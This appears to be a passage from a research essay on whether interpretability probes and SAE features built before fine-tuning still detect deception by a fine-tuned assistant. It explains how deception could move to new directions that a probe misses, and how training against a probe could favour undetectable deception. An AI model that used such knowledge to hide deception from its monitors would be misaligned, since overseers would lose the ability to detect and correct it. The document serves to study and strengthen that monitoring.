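The probe works as intended if the assistant uses the old deception feature, even though the probe was trained without examples of the assistant deceiving anyone. Its accuracy falls gradually as the feature's direction rotates. If deception has a new direction, the probe flags deceptive answers no more often than honest ones, and the developer could not detect this failure from the probe's readings.

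A fixed dictionary has the same blind spot, though a new direction may raise its reconstruction error on deceptive answers. The dictionary may also lack a single latent for the property that matters. When Jiralerspong and Bricken computed an "evil" direction in Llama from contrasting prompts, the closest of their 131,072 latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it, so that latent accounts for about 12% of the direction's squared length. Several latents together might cover much more, so a developer who watches one latent at a time could miss a change that would be obvious in their sum.

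Using the probe as a *training signal* is riskier. Suppose the later layers' tendency to deceive depends on the sum of the first and third coordinates, and some deceptive answers accidentally earn a high reward when this sum is 2. The activations $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,2)$ then produce the same deception. If training penalises the probe's reading, the first incurs a penalty of 2 and the second incurs none, so training favours deception along the third coordinate, which the probe can't detect.

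Without the penalty, fine-tuning doesn't particularly push the model away from the old direction, and reusing it is probably easier. The reuse of features in ordinary fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about what happens when developers train against a detector. The experiments in which models re-learned a penalised trait along other directions are consistent with this concern, though nobody has shown that those directions were new. Developers can keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking, but this helps only if the probes don't all rely on the direction that training has pushed the model to abandon.

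### How well detectors survive fine-tuning

Results for simple properties are encouraging. Du and colleagues took a truthfulness direction from base Llama and used it, in effect, as a fixed probe on the Instruct model, where it worked almost as well as that model's own direction. However, judging whether a city is in a given country is quite different from detecting deception by an assistant.

SAE dictionaries also transfer fairly well on average. Galichin and colleagues found this between base and chat models, and Anthropic found it between snapshots of Sonnet 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 result covers a shorter stretch of training because the SAE came from a model that was already fine-tuned.

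Directions can even be translated between unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy direction from Llama, found the shared crosscoder latents most similar to it, and combined the matching Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. But the crosscoder used activations from both models, so this shows that a direction can be translated once the new model exists, not that an old probe works unchanged.

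Successful steering with a direction is also weaker evidence than it seems that the direction will work as a probe. In OLMo-3, the earliest directions for evil could steer the final chat model despite a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with later ones. When steering, a researcher can make up for the poor match by adding about three times as much of the direction, but multiplying a probe's readings by three also multiplies the noise. In the toy example, a cosine of 0.3 lowers the average reading to 0.6, and the probe catches only about 4% of deceptive answers.

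The refusal direction from Llama's base model hardly affected the Instruct version. A developer who had finalized a refusal detector before fine-tuning might therefore have lost track of refusal, one of the most important behaviours that fine-tuning changed.

The simplest remedy is to retrain the probe on the finished model's activations, using the same passages about con artists and liars. This corrects for any rotation of the old feature. But if fine-tuning has created a new direction for the assistant's own deception, these passages won't activate it. Finding that direction requires examples of the finished model deceiving someone, which are hard to collect if the model rarely deceives or behaves well whenever it detects a test.

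A thorough experiment would fix a probe and its threshold on a base model, then apply both unchanged to a series of later checkpoints, including some that have learned to deceive in ways researchers can verify independently. At each checkpoint, the researchers would compare the old probe with one retrained on the same passages and one trained on the model's actual deceptive answers. If the retrained probe does better than the old one, the feature's direction has probably changed. If only the probe trained on actual deception works, the assistant is using something the passages don't activate, possibly a new direction. Repeating the experiment with the probe's output in the training loss would show how much harder detection becomes when the model is trained against the probe.

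### Whether the search favours old features

Even a few new features could justify alarm, because a single direction can make a model broadly misaligned and a probe built before fine-tuning could miss it completely. Detectors also matter most when other safeguards are weak, such as when a model recognises tests or its reasoning is hidden.

The safety-relevant features found so far mostly had counterparts in pre-training. Truthfulness, the assistant axis, sarcasm and the toxic persona all appear in ordinary text, and the fake-content features in Sonnet 4.5 very probably had counterparts there too. Monitoring these features can be useful. In GPT-4o, the toxic-persona latent gave a warning before misalignment was measurable. If fine-tuning usually works this way, developers can prepare detectors before fine-tuning and check them afterwards.

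This reply is weaker than the list makes it look, because the search methods tend to find features that existed before fine-tuning. The SAEs for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 could not have latents for directions that formed later, and ordinary crosscoders favour features that both models share.

Researchers work out what a latent means from the texts that activate it, which adds a further bias. Anthropic drew the published examples for its four fiction latents from an open dataset. A latent for fake content is easy to recognise this way, but a feature that fine-tuning built for one unusual situation might activate on almost nothing in such a dataset, or on text fragments with no obvious meaning. The latent with the third-largest rise on the synthetic honeypots is labelled "word fragments and partial tokens". That label may be accurate, but a new feature that the labelling process failed to identify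 could easily get a similar one.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the search finds 60% of the old features that matter for safety but only 5% of the new ones. If 80 of 100 such features are old, it finds 48 old ones and one new one, so 98% of its findings are old. If only 50 are old, it finds 30 old ones and two or three new ones, so about 92% are old. The search can therefore return mostly old features whether 20% or 50% of the features that matter for safety are new. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but researchers could estimate them by planting directions known to be absent from the base model and counting how many the search recovers.

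The bias doesn't undermine the evidence about the features that researchers have found. Toxic-persona directions do affect behaviour, and it makes sense to keep monitoring them. But an old detector's failure to flag a problem is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe, especially after long training or training against that detector. The evidence is stronger when methods with different weaknesses agree, such as an old probe, a retrained one, a crosscoder trained on both models, and the reconstruction error on risky prompts. Anthropic found no deception or secrecy features among those that changed most in Sonnet 4.5, but it warns that this does not rule them out.
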